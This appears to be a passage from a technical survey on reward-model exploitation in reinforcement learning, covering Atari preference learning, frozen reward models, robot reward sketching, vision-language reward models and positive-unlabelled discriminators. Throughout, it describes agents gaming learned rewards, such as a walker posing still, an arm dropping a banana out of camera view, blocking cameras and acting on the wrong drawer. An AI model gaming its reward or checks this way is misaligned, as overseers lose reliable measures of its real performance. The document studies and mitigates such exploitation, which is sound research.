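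When people supplied the labels, annotation during training also failed to prevent some lasting bad behaviour. In Pong and Breakout, the annotators favoured hitting the ball over scoring points, so the agent sometimes benefited from dropping the ball and getting an easy hit on the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, they marked down clips in which the character died, which the game doesn't punish, and the agent became passive. More comparisons from the same annotators would have reinforced this behaviour, because the reward model was learning their preferences. The annotators also made mistakes in 5% to 10% of comparisons, which had little effect in most games but did serious harm in Montezuma's Revenge.

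A good score in the other six games does not rule out exploitation. In *CriticHack* (2026), training a robot policy against the reward model Robometer raised its success rate at opening a drawer by 10.2 percentage points, but the policy also learned to act on the wrong object. The reward model scored successes highest and wrong-object attempts above other failures, so training turned some of the other failures into successes and some into wrong-object attempts. A total game score could conceal a similar mix of improvement and exploitation.

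### Annotations from the start of training only

A year earlier, Christiano and colleagues had run a related test in Atari games and on simulated robots. Their method normally collected comparisons throughout training, but in this test they collected them all at the beginning. They used 5,500 synthetic labels for each Atari game, averaging the results over three runs, and 700 for each robot task, averaging over five. The agents performed poorly. In Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and repeated the same sequence of shots in endless volleys.

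Christiano and colleagues blamed distribution shift. A beginner at Pong loses almost every point, so early clips mostly show how points are lost. A reward model trained on them captures only part of the true reward, and an agent can best maximise that part by never letting a rally end.

Christiano and colleagues' reward model lacked annotations of skilled play. Spreading comparisons over the whole of training fixes this problem, but it does not necessarily make a frozen reward model work for a new agent. Ibarz and colleagues' frozen model had annotations from every stage of one agent's training and still failed in three games when used to train another agent.

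### Later tests with new agents

In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) repeated the second kind of test with many more runs. Their main task was HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot that earns reward for running forward. They varied how long the original agent trained between rounds of annotation, so that its total training ranged from 1 million to 8 million steps, and kept the number of comparisons fixed. For each setting they learned ten reward models, froze them, and trained five new agents on each.

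Longer training made the original agents better but the new agents worse. With 8 million steps, nearly all the annotated clips showed fast running, and few showed the stages between falling and running well. McKinney and colleagues suspect that the reward model therefore gave poor guidance to new agents, which have to pass through those stages. If so, choosing the reward model from the most successful run, as Ibarz and colleagues did, may have made failure more likely. However, the effect did not appear clearly in McKinney and colleagues' simpler environments.

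One of those environments showed a second cause. It has two rooms joined by a doorway, and the agent earns reward for staying in the inner one. The original agents mostly stayed there, so the reward model had little data on the outer room and sometimes assigned it high rewards by accident. McKinney and colleagues call such regions reward delusions. With a single reward model, some new agents did much better than the originals, but almost as many did much worse, earning close to nothing. With the average of five reward models, every new agent did at least as well as its original, because the models rarely made the same accidental high predictions and averaging shrank them. The original agents did equally well in both cases, so watching them would not have revealed the problem. Ibarz and colleagues used a single reward model, and averaging several might have reduced the damage, though the two-room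 environment is much simpler than Montezuma's Revenge.

A frozen reward function can also remain useful when a new agent is trained on it. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) started with flawed handwritten reward functions for simulated traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and a small grid game. In each round, they trained a policy on the current reward function, had a synthetic annotator compare its behaviour with that of a reference policy, and fitted a correction that mainly lowered rewards the comparisons showed to be too high. They then froze the corrected reward function and trained new policies on it. In the traffic, pandemic and insulin tasks, the new policies came close to the best achievable performance.

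Training for longer than in the repair rounds did not hurt performance in the traffic and pandemic tasks, but eventually did in the insulin task. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues therefore advise training a new policy for the same number of steps as in those rounds. They also tested rival methods that kept collecting preferences throughout, and several oscillated or got worse as comparisons accumulated. Small changes in a reward function can produce large changes in the policy, so an update that fixes one error may introduce another. The way comparisons were chosen also mattered.

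### When updates make the reward model worse

Continued updates help only if the new labels are sound. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, studied seven tasks in which the agent observes a reward, but a flawed one. In one task, a robot arm earns a bonus of 50 for holding its tip in a small, irrelevant region. They trained a reward model on data in which the agent had not triggered the flaw, then froze the model and continued training the policy. A reward model that kept learning from every observed reward would have learned the bonus too.

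Over ten runs per task, agents trained on a frozen reward model matched those trained on the true reward in five of the seven tasks. They failed badly in a grid game where a shortcut carries a penalty that disappears when no supervisor is present, with nine of the ten runs ending below the worst run trained on the true reward. Average performance held up in Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, but in one run the policy drove the predicted return far above anything achievable while its true performance collapsed.

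Opryshko and colleagues' own method lets the reward model keep learning but screens the data first. When an observed reward differs noticeably from the prediction, the method trains two temporary copies of the agent, one with the new step and one without. It keeps the step only if the first copy's behaviour scores at least as high as the second's under the current reward and value estimates. Agents trained this way performed about as well as those trained on the true reward in all seven tasks, including the supervisor game. The comparison with freezing is unfair in one task, where an agent waters tomatoes and a bucket makes every tomato look watered. The screening there used a model of the tomatoes' real condition, which the frozen reward model did not have.

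## Physical robots trained from reward sketches

Continued annotation corrected exploitation in Atari, but those agents played 50 million steps. Cabi and colleagues controlled their robot arm at 10 steps a second, so that many steps would take 58 days of continuous operation. They instead trained policies offline on stored recordings and kept the reward model fixed during training. After training, they ran the policy on the robot, looked for exploitation and annotated again.

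The arm worked over a basket 35 cm square, with cameras around the basket and on its wrist. Its main tasks were lifting a green object, stacking the green object on a red one, and lifting a cloth. An episode lasted up to 20 seconds, or 200 steps.

### From a sketch to a reward model

An operator first demonstrated the new task by controlling the arm. Annotators then drew progress curves for some of these demonstrations. In later rounds, they mostly drew curves for episodes from trained policies. A green band at the top of the sketching tool marked the task as achieved, and a drawn value above 0.85 counted as success. The reward model learned to use the camera images and the arm's sensor readings to give each frame a reward between 0 and 1.

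Two losses trained it. Write s(x) for the value drawn at frame x and r̂(x) for the predicted reward. The ranking loss applies to two frames of the same episode when the annotator drew y more than 0.2 above x:

L_rank = max{0, r̂(x) − r̂(y) + 0.1}.

It is zero once the model scores y at least 0.1 above x. The success loss applies to single frames:

L_success = max{0, 0.9 − r̂(x)} if s(x) > 0.85, and max{0, r̂(x) − 0.7} if s(x) < 0.85.

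The total is L_rank + 10 L_success.

Regression on the drawn values would have produced errors because the annotators used different scales. Suppose one annotator draws 0.4 when the gripper closes on the block and 0.7 when the block hangs above the red one, while another draws 0.2 and 0.5 for the same two moments. Regression predicts 0.3 and 0.6, which differ from each annotator's values by 0.1. The ranking loss requires only that the second moment score at least 0.1 above the first, so one pair of predictions can fit both sketches.

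The ranking loss compares frames only within an episode, so on its own it would let the model score every frame of a failed episode above every frame of a successful one. The success loss prevents this by pushing the scores of all successful frames above 0.9 and all others below 0.7. This loss relies on annotators agreeing about whether the task is done, which is probably easier than agreeing about how close it is to done.

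### Scoring the whole store

Annotators sketched 894 episodes for lifting and 1,201 for stacking, out of about 37,900 recorded episodes with rigid objects. For the cloth, they sketched 585 out of about 36,500. They therefore sketched between 1.6% and 3.2% of the available episodes for each task. At 500 frames a minute, one person would need about 6 hours to sketch the lifting episodes and about 8 for the stacking episodes. About a tenth of the sketches were used only for validation.

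The finished reward model scored every recording in the store, including those made for other tasks. Much of the store came from a script that moved the gripper to random places and opened and closed it at random, mostly in empty air. In each training batch, a quarter of the data came from the target task and the rest from the whole store.

The team tested the final policies under three conditions. The normal condition used familiar rectangular green blocks and large red objects. The hard condition used more varied objects, with smaller red ones in more varied places. The unseen condition used green objects that never appeared in training. Each condition had 10 starting positions, and a person judged success.

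| Task and recordings used to train the policy | Normal | Hard | Unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifting, whole store | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| Lifting, without the random script | 80% | 70% | 20% |
| Lifting, lifting recordings only | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Stacking, whole store | 60% | 40% | 40% |
| Stacking, without the random script | 50% | 30% | 30% |
| Stacking, stacking recordings only | 0% | 10% | 0% |

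The cloth policy succeeded in 74% of 50 trials from random starting conditions. Each success rate in the table comes from only 10 trials, and 8 successes out of 10 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 44% to 97%. Most gaps between neighbouring rows could therefore easily be due to chance. Without recordings from other tasks, lifting fell from 21 successes in 30 trials to none, and stacking fell from 14 to 1. These drops are far too large to be chance.

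The reward model was the same in every row for a task, so the collapse came from the policy's training data. That data became both smaller and less varied, since the store held only 8,500 lifting and 10,300 stacking episodes. But dropping the random script's episodes removed about a third of the store and did little harm with familiar objects, so quantity is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Cabi and colleagues credit variety. An offline learner cannot try an action to find out that it is useless, but recordings of aimless movement labelled with low predicted rewards probably supply that information. The learning algorithm also mattered, since lifting success fell to 30%, 20% and 10% when the team replaced a value network that predicts the whole distribution of returns with one that predicts only the average. Offline algorithms also differ in how badly reward errors affect them, as a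 later case shows.

### Repairing delusions

Policies from early rounds often exploited reward delusions. To repair a delusion, an annotator sketched rewards for some of the episodes that showed it. The team then retrained the reward model, used it to rescore the stored episodes and trained a new policy. They repeated this two or three times per task, until the reward predictions looked satisfactory.

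A policy can exploit the reward model even on frames where both losses are zero. Any score below 0.7 is acceptable for an unsuccessful frame. Suppose the policy receives the predicted value as its reward at every step, without discounting. An arm that hovers for 200 steps at a predicted 0.65 collects 130. An arm that averages 0.3 for 150 steps, then succeeds and stays at 0.95 for the last 50, collects 92.5. A sketch of the hovering episode would help if it placed the hovering well below other moments in that episode, or if the annotator's low values led the model to score similar frames lower elsewhere.

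Cabi and colleagues choose three stacking episodes to illustrate the improvement. A policy trained on about 82% of the eventual data picked up the green block and dropped it, one trained on 94% tried to place it, and the final policy succeeded. But in the main text they don't count the delusions or compare repaired reward models with unrepaired ones. Each round also added new recordings, so the improvement can't be attributed to the repair alone. The nearest controlled evidence comes from simulation, where Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that correcting a flawed reward function took far fewer preferences than learning one from scratch.

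This kind of repair makes better use of each annotation than the random clips in the Atari experiments did. A person who sees a trick once can send that episode for sketching, without waiting for the trick to become common. However, each policy trains to completion on the faulty reward and then runs on a real robot. The team confined the gripper to a space 15 cm high above the basket, which limited the damage a bad policy could do.

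In a separate experiment, Cabi and colleagues shortened the cycle by refining the reward model while the policy trained. The policy learned to insert a USB key into a computer port, training on the robot from scratch without the historical store. Annotators sketched 100 demonstrations at the start and about 65 more episodes during training. In three repetitions, the average success rate passed 80% within 8 hours. About 1,900 full-length 15-second episodes fit into that time, so the extra sketches covered roughly one episode in 30. The experiment had no run without the extra sketches, so their contribution is unknown here too.

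### One reward model for many tasks

Cabi and colleagues needed hundreds of sketches for each new task. Most recent work instead trains a single vision-language model on recordings of many tasks, so a new task needs only a written instruction. But the public recordings are mostly successful demonstrations, and a model trained only on successes learns little about how to recognise failure.

*RoboReward* creates examples of failure from videos of robots succeeding. Its training set has 45,072 pairs of a video and a score from 1 to 5, many of them from Open X-Embodiment, a collection of about a million robot demonstrations. One technique keeps the video and changes the instruction. A video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot is a partial success if the instruction was to put the pepper on a shelf, and a failure if it was to clean the pot. The other cuts the video short. Language models write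 the new instructions, and a vision-language model rejects labels that don't fit. The set also includes real failures scored by people. When the smaller of the two trained models was trained without the created failures, its average error rose from 0.85 to 1.45 points.

*Robometer* trains a reward model on more than a million recordings, including real failures, which it uses without scoring them. In a successful demonstration, the target for each frame is the fraction of time elapsed. A failed recording has no such target, so the model instead learns to rank it below a success at the same instruction. It also learns from demonstrations played partly in reverse, in which the robot appears to undo its work. The team measured how well the model's scores ordered failed, mediocre and successful attempts on scenes and robots outside the training data, using a scale from −1 to 1. Training on elapsed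 time alone gave 0.31, training with ranking but without real failures gave 0.54, and adding the failures gave 0.64.

Elapsed time is a crude pseudo-label because it increases even when a robot makes no progress. Two later projects therefore went back to annotating what happens within an episode. *Event2Reward* (2026) starts from about 100,000 real-robot recordings and marks where progress stalls, reverses or recovers. It turns these marks into comparisons between moments of the same recording, much like those in Cabi and colleagues' ranking loss. The language model GPT-5.6 Sol and human annotators worked independently, and on a subset of 8,146 recordings they agreed on the main category 88% of the time.

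Cao, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Grana*, had annotators mark where each subtask ends and where execution was clumsy or lost ground. If a task has K subtasks, k of them are complete and the current one is a fraction p done, then overall progress is

P = (k + p)/K.

A robot halfway through the seventh of nine steps in assembling a model aeroplane has P = 6.5/9, or 0.72. If it drops the screw, P falls to 6/9, or 0.67, and the robot keeps the credit for the six finished steps. In a trial with 12 annotators, marking a minute of video this way took 1.5 minutes, compared with 2.6 minutes for assigning numerical scores. Reviewers accepted 90% of these annotations without revision, compared with 76% of the numerical scores. Cabi and colleagues' sketching, at 500 frames annotated per minute, would take about 1.2 minutes per minute of video, so the newer method may not be faster. But it suits tasks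 that last several minutes and have many setbacks, because a freehand curve is harder to draw consistently for them.

After training on 200 mostly short tasks, the *Grana* model adapted to each of five long assembly tasks using 15 annotated recordings. Its progress estimates had errors 16% to 32% lower than those of the best competing model. For two shorter tasks, it scored recordings of policies without any annotations. New policies trained offline on those scores inserted a star-shaped piece in 13 of 20 trials and moved tubes to a rack in 8 of 12, compared with 10 and 5 using the best competing reward. Cao and colleagues did not test whether a policy trained online with the model's scores as its reward learns to exploit the model.

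### Exploitation of general reward models

Results vary widely when a policy practises against such a model. In *RoboReward*'s own test, a real arm trained on the larger model's scores went from 5% to 50% success at moving a toy monkey and from 10% to 80% at opening a drawer. With a person scoring each episode instead, it reached 75% and 90%. But *Robometer* reports that the smaller RoboReward model often gave the highest score for picking up the wrong object, which ended episodes early and reinforced the mistake. In that experiment, run by the Robometer team, training on RoboReward's scores took a policy from 20% to 55% success, while training on Robometer's took it to 85%.

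Exploitation is worse when the policy starts from random movements, because it visits many states that look unlike any demonstration. In *SOLE-R1*, Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) trained policies this way on 40 tasks, using only predicted rewards. When the reward model was a general-purpose model from 2025, policies reached 50% success on only 7 tasks with GPT-5 and 5 with Gemini 3 Pro. Most failures combined high predicted progress with low true reward. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) describes the same pattern in a nut-assembly task, where false positives raised the predicted reward although the robot never completed the task.

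Schroeder and colleagues' own reward model led to at least 50% success on 24 of the 40 tasks. When it failed, it more often gave low rewards that were too flat to learn from. Its training data included simulated demonstrations that the team disrupted with random actions. A version trained only on expert videos, even with some segments reversed, was exploited far more often. This result fits Cabi and colleagues' practice of sketching rewards for episodes from imperfect policies.

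The way a system turns predicted progress into reward also affects whether a robot can exploit prediction errors. If the reward at every step is the predicted progress, a robot can accumulate reward by lingering in an overrated state, like the hovering arm above. If the reward is only the change in predicted progress, the undiscounted rewards over an episode add up to the final prediction minus the first, so lingering adds nothing. Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Robo-Dopamine*, use a related method called policy-invariant reward shaping. In its standard form, the method adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to a task reward when the robot moves from state s to s′, where Φ is the predicted progress. Errors in Φ can then slow learning but don't change which policy is best. The task reward still has to be right, and a system that rewards only changes in predicted progress still fails if its model scores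 a failed final state as a success.

### Accurate models that reward the wrong object

Researchers disagree about whether a reward model's accuracy on recordings predicts its value in training. On three simulated tasks, *RoboReward* found a correlation of 0.83 between the two. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026), a survey, warns that an accurate progress estimator can still be unsuitable for controlling a robot, and that an unfaithful one can still improve a policy. The drawer experiment in *CriticHack* is the clearest example of an accurate model doing harm. The simulated robot must open the middle drawer of a cabinet, and its typical error is opening the upper one. The table shows how much each training reward changed the rates of success and of this error, in percentage points.

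| Reward used in training | Success | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward, larger model | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Simulator's true signal | +13.9 | +1.6 |
| Robometer on re-rendered images | +14.1 | +1.9 |

Before training, Robometer scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time. When compared only with wrong-drawer failures, successes scored higher 54% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. The overall rate was high because most failures were feeble attempts that scored low.

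The mathematics of training with a penalty for leaving the initial policy explains why both outcomes rose. If π₀(τ) is the initial probability of an episode τ and β sets the strength of the penalty, the best policy under the predicted reward r̂ is

π(τ) ∝ π₀(τ) exp(r̂(τ)/β).

Under light optimisation, a kind of outcome becomes more common exactly when its average predicted reward exceeds the average over all episodes, which resembles the condition that Shang and colleagues derived for single outputs. Successes averaged 0.64, wrong-drawer failures 0.61 and all episodes 0.32. A rough calculation with the formula, using β = 0.5 and giving each episode the average score of its kind, predicts that successes rise from 17% to 30% and wrong-drawer failures from 14% to 23%. The trained policies reached 27% and 25%.

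The behavior also appeared on a real arm. Over 120 trials for each reward, policies trained in simulation on Robometer opened the wrong drawer 24% of the time, compared with 8% for the initial policy and 10% for policies trained on the true reward.

Because the condition depends only on the initial policy's episodes, developers can check it before training. They run the policy, label the outcomes and see whether wrong-object failures outscore the episodes they would replace. This takes 120 to 512 episodes, compared with 5,040 for one training run. The check was correct in all nine of *CriticHack*'s main studies, and in seven of them the prediction was made before training. Training on Robometer raised wrong-object stacks from 20% to 69% in one stacking arrangement that the check flagged, and reduced them to zero in the two that it cleared.

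The repair in the table's last row needs no labels. After each episode, the simulator returns every object not named in the instruction to its starting position, renders the images again and passes them to Robometer. An episode that opened the wrong drawer then looks as if little had happened. In the flagged stacking arrangement, training on these images eliminated wrong-object stacks and raised success from 19% to 82%. People can do the check without a simulator by watching videos of the initial policy, but the repair requires resetting the objects and rendering the scene again.

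## Using unlabelled experience to detect unreliable reward predictions

Cabi and colleagues' robots needed people to sketch new episodes after each round of training, and the drawer repair in *CriticHack* needed a simulator that could reset objects. Xu and Denil's method needs neither. Annotation ends before the policy starts training, and the method then uses only the unlabelled states that the agent visits to try to identify where the reward model's predictions are unreliable.

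It adds a second network, the discriminator D, which takes a state and outputs a number between 0 and 1. A high number means that the reward model is probably reliable in that state. The agent receives

r̃(s) = r̂(s) if D(s) > 0.5, and r̃(s) = 0 otherwise.

Suppose the arm holds up the banana in full view of the cameras, the reward model predicts 0.8 and D is 0.9. The agent receives 0.8. If the arm then drops the banana and moves out of view while the reward model still predicts 0.8, a D of 0.2 cuts the reward to 0. This works only if rewards are never negative, as Xu and Denil specify. In a task that subtracts one point per step, a reward of 0 would be an improvement, so the agent would look for unfamiliar states instead of avoiding them.

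The annotated states serve as examples of reliable predictions, because the designers fitted the reward model to them and can check its error there. The replay buffer probably contains many examples of unreliable predictions, but the designers don't know which they are.

### Why agent experience is not a set of negative examples

*SERL* (2024), a software suite for training real robots, offers a shortcut for classifiers that recognise task success. It adds every state the policy visits to the classifier's training set with a negative label and updates the classifier after each iteration. If the policy finds a state that the classifier mistakes for success, that state soon appears among the negatives and its reward drops.

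But the agent also visits states in which the reward model is right, and should do so more often as it improves. Under this scheme, a frame of the arm holding the banana is labelled positive if it comes from the annotated set and negative if it comes from the agent. A flexible network can fit both labels by memorising the annotated images or by using an irrelevant difference such as the lighting. It then classifies all the agent's states as negative, including the good ones.

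Designers could instead collect real negative examples. According to *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (2019), how badly a policy exploits a success classifier depends heavily on the negative examples, and only a set that covers the whole state space rules out exploitation. In that project, the user labels a modest number of states during training, so a person must be available.

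Xu and Denil leave the agent's states unlabelled. They assume that a share η of them are reliable, without assuming which ones. Training a classifier from positive examples and an unlabelled mixture of positives and negatives is called positive-unlabelled learning, and η is the class prior.

### The positive-unlabelled risk

With the usual logarithmic loss, calling a state reliable costs −log D(s) and calling it unreliable costs −log(1 − D(s)). The derivation needs four averages:

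- P⁺, the average cost of calling the annotated states reliable
- P⁻, the average cost of calling the annotated states unreliable
- U⁻, the average cost of calling the agent's states unreliable
- N⁻, the average cost of calling the truly unreliable states unreliable

If people had labelled the unreliable states, the discriminator could minimise the ordinary classification risk,

R = ηP⁺ + (1 − η)N⁻.

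N⁻ is unknown, but the agent's states are a mixture. If the reliable ones among them are distributed like the annotated states, then

U⁻ = ηP⁻ + (1 − η)N⁻, so (1 − η)N⁻ = U⁻ − ηP⁻.

Substituting this into the risk gives

R = ηP⁺ + U⁻ − ηP⁻.

Every term can now be computed from annotated and unlabelled states. For example, if η is 0.5, U⁻ is 0.6 and P⁻ is 0.9, the negative-class term U⁻ − ηP⁻ is 0.6 − 0.45 = 0.15.

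For a fixed classifier, this estimate of the risk is correct on average. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator* (Kiryo, Niu and colleagues, 2017) explains that it can even be more precise than an estimate from a few real negatives. With n_p positive and n_u unlabelled examples, the error in the negative-class part of the risk shrinks in proportion to η/√n_p + 1/√n_u. With n_n real negatives, it shrinks in proportion to (1 − η)/√n_n. If η is 0.5, the first expression is about 0.054 for 100 positives and 59,900 unlabelled examples, and the second is about 0.071 for 50 real negatives. However, this comparison is meaningful only for simple models.

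### The non-negative correction

The quantity (1 − η)N⁻ is an average of losses and so cannot be negative, but its estimate U⁻ − ηP⁻ can fall below zero because P⁻ grows without limit as the network becomes more confident about the annotated states. With η = 0.5, if memorisation raises P⁻ from 0.9 to 1.4 while U⁻ stays at 0.6, the estimate becomes 0.6 − 0.7 = −0.10. Training to minimise the risk then encourages more memorisation. Once D reaches 0.99 on every annotated state, P⁻ is 4.6 and the estimate is −1.7 if U⁻ is still 0.6.

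Kiryo and colleagues saw this happen with handwritten digits. They trained a network to separate even digits from odd ones using 100 labelled even digits and 59,900 unlabelled digits. The estimated risk on the training data fell below zero, while the risk on test data ended higher than that of a network trained on 100 even and 50 odd digits. Their correction replaces a negative estimate with zero:

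R̃ = ηP⁺ + max(0, U⁻ − ηP⁻).

In the example, −0.10 becomes 0. Clipping alone would leave ηP⁺ as the only active term, and minimising that still pushes D towards 1 on the annotated states. When the other term is negative, the training algorithm therefore takes a step that raises it, making the network less confident about the annotated states or more likely to accept unlabelled ones. Because small batches give noisy estimates, designers can also replace the 0 in the formula with −β, so that this step applies only when the term falls below −β.

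Xu and Denil adopted this algorithm. Their 2020 published version is the better one to implement, because the 2019 preprint gives the corrective step for both cases and swaps the expert and agent averages in one formula.

The correction limits how many of the agent's states the discriminator can reject, whereas training with negative labels imposes no such limit. With an η of 0.5 and D at 0.99 on every annotated state, the term stays non-negative only if U⁻ is at least 2.3. This holds, for example, if D is also 0.99 on half of the agent's states and close to 0 on the rest. The discriminator can therefore score the annotated states highly only if it also scores about half of the agent's experience highly.

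### Experiments on walking, lifting and stacking

Xu and Denil tested the method on a simulated two-legged walker and a simulated arm, which had to lift a banana or stack a red cube on a blue one. To produce the annotated data, they trained a policy on the true reward and recorded its behaviour at stages from random movement to mastery. The reward model and the discriminator saw only images, while the policy received low-dimensional measurements such as joint positions. The policy therefore did not have to learn to interpret images, which could have obscured differences between the rewards.

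| Task | Annotated trajectories | Steps in each | η |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | 50 | 1,000 | 0.5 |
| Lifting | 50 | 400 | 0.5 |
| Stacking | 200 | 400 | 0.7 |

The 50 lifting trajectories supplied 20,000 annotated states, and the 200 stacking trajectories supplied 80,000. β was 0.7 for stacking and 0 for the other tasks, so for stacking the corrective step applied only after the negative-class term fell below −0.7.

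Xu and Denil compared five rewards. Two were the plain reward model and the minimum of several reward models' predictions. The other three used a discriminator as a filter. The discriminator was trained with negative labels for the agent's states in one, with the uncorrected positive-unlabelled risk in another, and with the corrected risk in the third.

Taking the minimum of two networks' outputs comes from work on real robots. In *A Practical Approach to Insertion with Variable Socket Position*, Vecerik, Sushkov and colleagues (2018) trained an arm to insert a peg into a hole with 0.5 mm of clearance and a flexible clip into a housing. A network classified success from images taken by a camera in the gripper, and the arm received a reward of 1 when the network's output exceeded 88%. Policies sometimes exploited false positives. Vecerik and colleagues suspected this happened because the policy's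 inputs included features from inside the network. They trained a second network, kept its features out of the policy's inputs, and gave the reward only when both outputs exceeded 88%. In their experiments, this stopped the exploitation even though they did not update either network while the policy trained.

Taking the minimum of the networks' reward predictions helps if the networks make different mistakes. If each of two networks independently overrates 5% of unfamiliar states, both overrate only 0.25% of them. But networks trained on the same annotations can make the same mistakes.

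On the walker, all the filters did well. The policy trained on the plain reward model stopped improving early. The policy trained on the ensemble's minimum did better at first but soon got worse. Xu and Denil concluded that none of the models in the ensemble was reliable in the states this policy had reached.

In lifting, the corrected filter led to policies about as good as those trained on the true reward. The other four methods did worse and performed similarly to one another. The policy trained with the negative-label filter improved at first and then slowly declined. In stacking, the policies trained with the negative-label and corrected filters performed similarly at first, but the negative-label policy then stalled and declined, while the corrected-filter policy reached the best achievable performance. Xu and Denil report these results mainly as learning curves, each the average of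 five runs with a 95% confidence interval.

They also varied η in the lifting task. The plain reward model's predictions for the policy it trained were much too high, and the negative-label filter's were much too low, even though the two policies performed about equally badly. The corrected filter had its smallest prediction errors and its best policy at η = 0.5.

In a final test, they changed the objects the arm was supposed to ignore. The annotated images showed cubes 5 cm across, but the agent trained with blocks measuring 4 × 4 × 8 cm. A discriminator could therefore separate the two sets of images perfectly by block shape, without learning anything about the reward model. The corrected filter still led to near-optimal lifting and beat the negative-label filter. One would expect this from the limit on rejection, since a discriminator that relied on block shape would reject all of the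 agent's states. However, the test covers only an irrelevant change of scene. Changing the banana or the camera angle could also make the reward model itself less accurate.

### Three ways of exploiting a camera

The plain reward model failed differently in each task. The walker stayed still in a pose that looked like walking, and the reward model kept predicting high reward. The lifting arm dropped the banana while the gripper was outside the camera view, and the predicted reward stayed high. In stacking, the arm blocked the cameras' view of all the objects.

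A person watching the whole scene would notice the lifting and stacking failures at once, but the reward model had only the images. An image in which the gripper is missing or the arm fills the frame gives little information about whether the task is done, so the predicted reward depends on how the network happens to extrapolate. If it predicts a high reward for such images, the policy learns to move the gripper out of view or block the camera with the arm.

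With the corrected filter, the reward fell to zero after the walker stopped moving and, in the lifting task, as soon as the gripper left the view. In the stacking task, the filter suppressed the reward once the arm got in the way. These are individual episodes chosen to illustrate the method, and Xu and Denil don't report how often the filter missed an exploit or rejected a good state. The improved policies are stronger evidence that the filter worked overall.

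### The parallel failure in imitation learning

Xu and Denil found the opposite error in generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon introduced in 2016. GAIL learns from demonstrations without reward values. A discriminator learns to distinguish the expert's states from the agent's, and the agent receives

r(s) = −log(1 − D(s)),

where D(s) is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the state came from the expert. The agent then trains to obtain more of this reward, the discriminator trains on the agent's new behaviour, and the cycle repeats. In theory it ends when the two kinds of behaviour are indistinguishable. Published formulas for GAIL can look contradictory because Ho and Ermon used the opposite labels. As *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) explains, most modern implementations label the expert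 1 and the learner 0, as here.

Early in training, the expert lifts the banana and the agent doesn't, so moving towards the expert's behaviour helps with the task. Once the agent starts to succeed, its successes still count as negative examples, and the discriminator has to find other differences between agent and expert. It may memorise the demonstrations or use details of the image that have nothing to do with lifting. If D falls from 0.5 to 0.01 on everything the agent does, the reward falls from 0.69 to 0.01, even when the agent succeeds. Whereas a reward delusion gives the agent too much reward for the wrong behaviour, this error gives it almost none for the right behaviour, so it has little to learn from.

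The remedy is to use the same positive-unlabelled risk, with demonstrations as the positive examples and the agent's experience as an unlabelled mixture of successes and failures. The discriminator then learns to separate successes from failures rather than the expert from the agent, and the agent's successes can serve as further examples of good behaviour.

Xu and Denil tested the discriminators from the lifting task on held-out demonstrations. GAIL's discriminator had memorised its training set, so it continued to accept those demonstrations but increasingly rejected the held-out ones, although both came from the same expert. The corrected discriminator accepted both sets throughout, and both discriminators rejected recorded failures.

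The corrected discriminator also accepted more of the agent's states as the policy improved, with the accepted share ending close to the chosen η of 0.5. Xu and Denil treat this as a sign that the discriminator was right. But with ample data, minimising the risk pushes the average of D over the agent's states towards η anyway, so the agreement is weak evidence about the policy's true success rate.

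All versions performed close to the expert on the walker task. In lifting, GAIL without extra regularisation failed from the start. Heavily distorting the images during training helped GAIL learn the task, but the corrected method learned faster and reached near-expert performance. In stacking, GAIL's discriminator began to overfit after about 10 million steps. The corrected method's peak performance was much better than GAIL's but still below the expert's. The 2020 version also reports that the corrected method eventually overfits in both arm tasks, where its performance tends to level off and then decline.

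An independent comparison was less favourable to the positive-unlabelled loss. Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, trained more than 500,000 agents on ten simulated control tasks while varying dozens of design choices. On average, the loss did worse than general-purpose ways of preventing overfitting, such as dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. This was partly because the loss worked well only when the discriminator's learning rate was very low, 100 to 300 times lower than the best rate for the policy.

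Orsini and colleagues found that the four easiest tasks needed no special protection against overfitting. On the tasks where such protection helped, several methods usually performed about equally well once their settings were tuned. Spectral normalisation, which limits how sharply a network's output can change with its input, was among the best except on the two tasks with human demonstrations (opening a door and hammering a nail), where the positive-unlabelled loss did better. These results concern imitation only and don't test the filter for reward predictions. The tasks also supplied measurements of the robot and objects instead of images, so the discriminators had fewer irrelevant details to exploit than Xu and Denil's did.

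### What the discriminator measures

The filter never sees the reward model's errors on new states. With unlimited data and a fully flexible network, it is possible to work out what it measures instead. Let p(s) be how common a state is among the annotated states and u(s) how common it is in the agent's experience. The state contributes

−ηp(s) log D(s) − (u(s) − ηp(s)) log(1 − D(s))

to the positive-unlabelled risk. Where u(s) is at least ηp(s), the minimum is at

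D(s) = ηp(s)/u(s).

The filter accepts a state if D(s) is above 0.5, which means that u(s) must be below 2ηp(s). When η is 0.5, the filter accepts only states that are less common in the agent's experience than in the annotations.

This plausibly explains how the filter caught the exploits. Once a policy learned to hide the gripper, images without a gripper became common in the buffer but stayed rare among the annotations. But successful states also become more common as a policy improves. If the banana is in the air in 10% of the annotated states, the ideal discriminator would start to reject such states once they made up more than 10% of the buffer.

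Xu and Denil's policies kept improving, so their discriminators evidently did not behave in this ideal way. Image distortion, dropout and a low learning rate probably kept them from tracking frequencies so closely. The annotated set may also have helped, because it mixed experience from every stage of another policy's training. A buffer that keeps most of an agent's training history would contain a similar mix, and annotations from a single stage would match that buffer less well.

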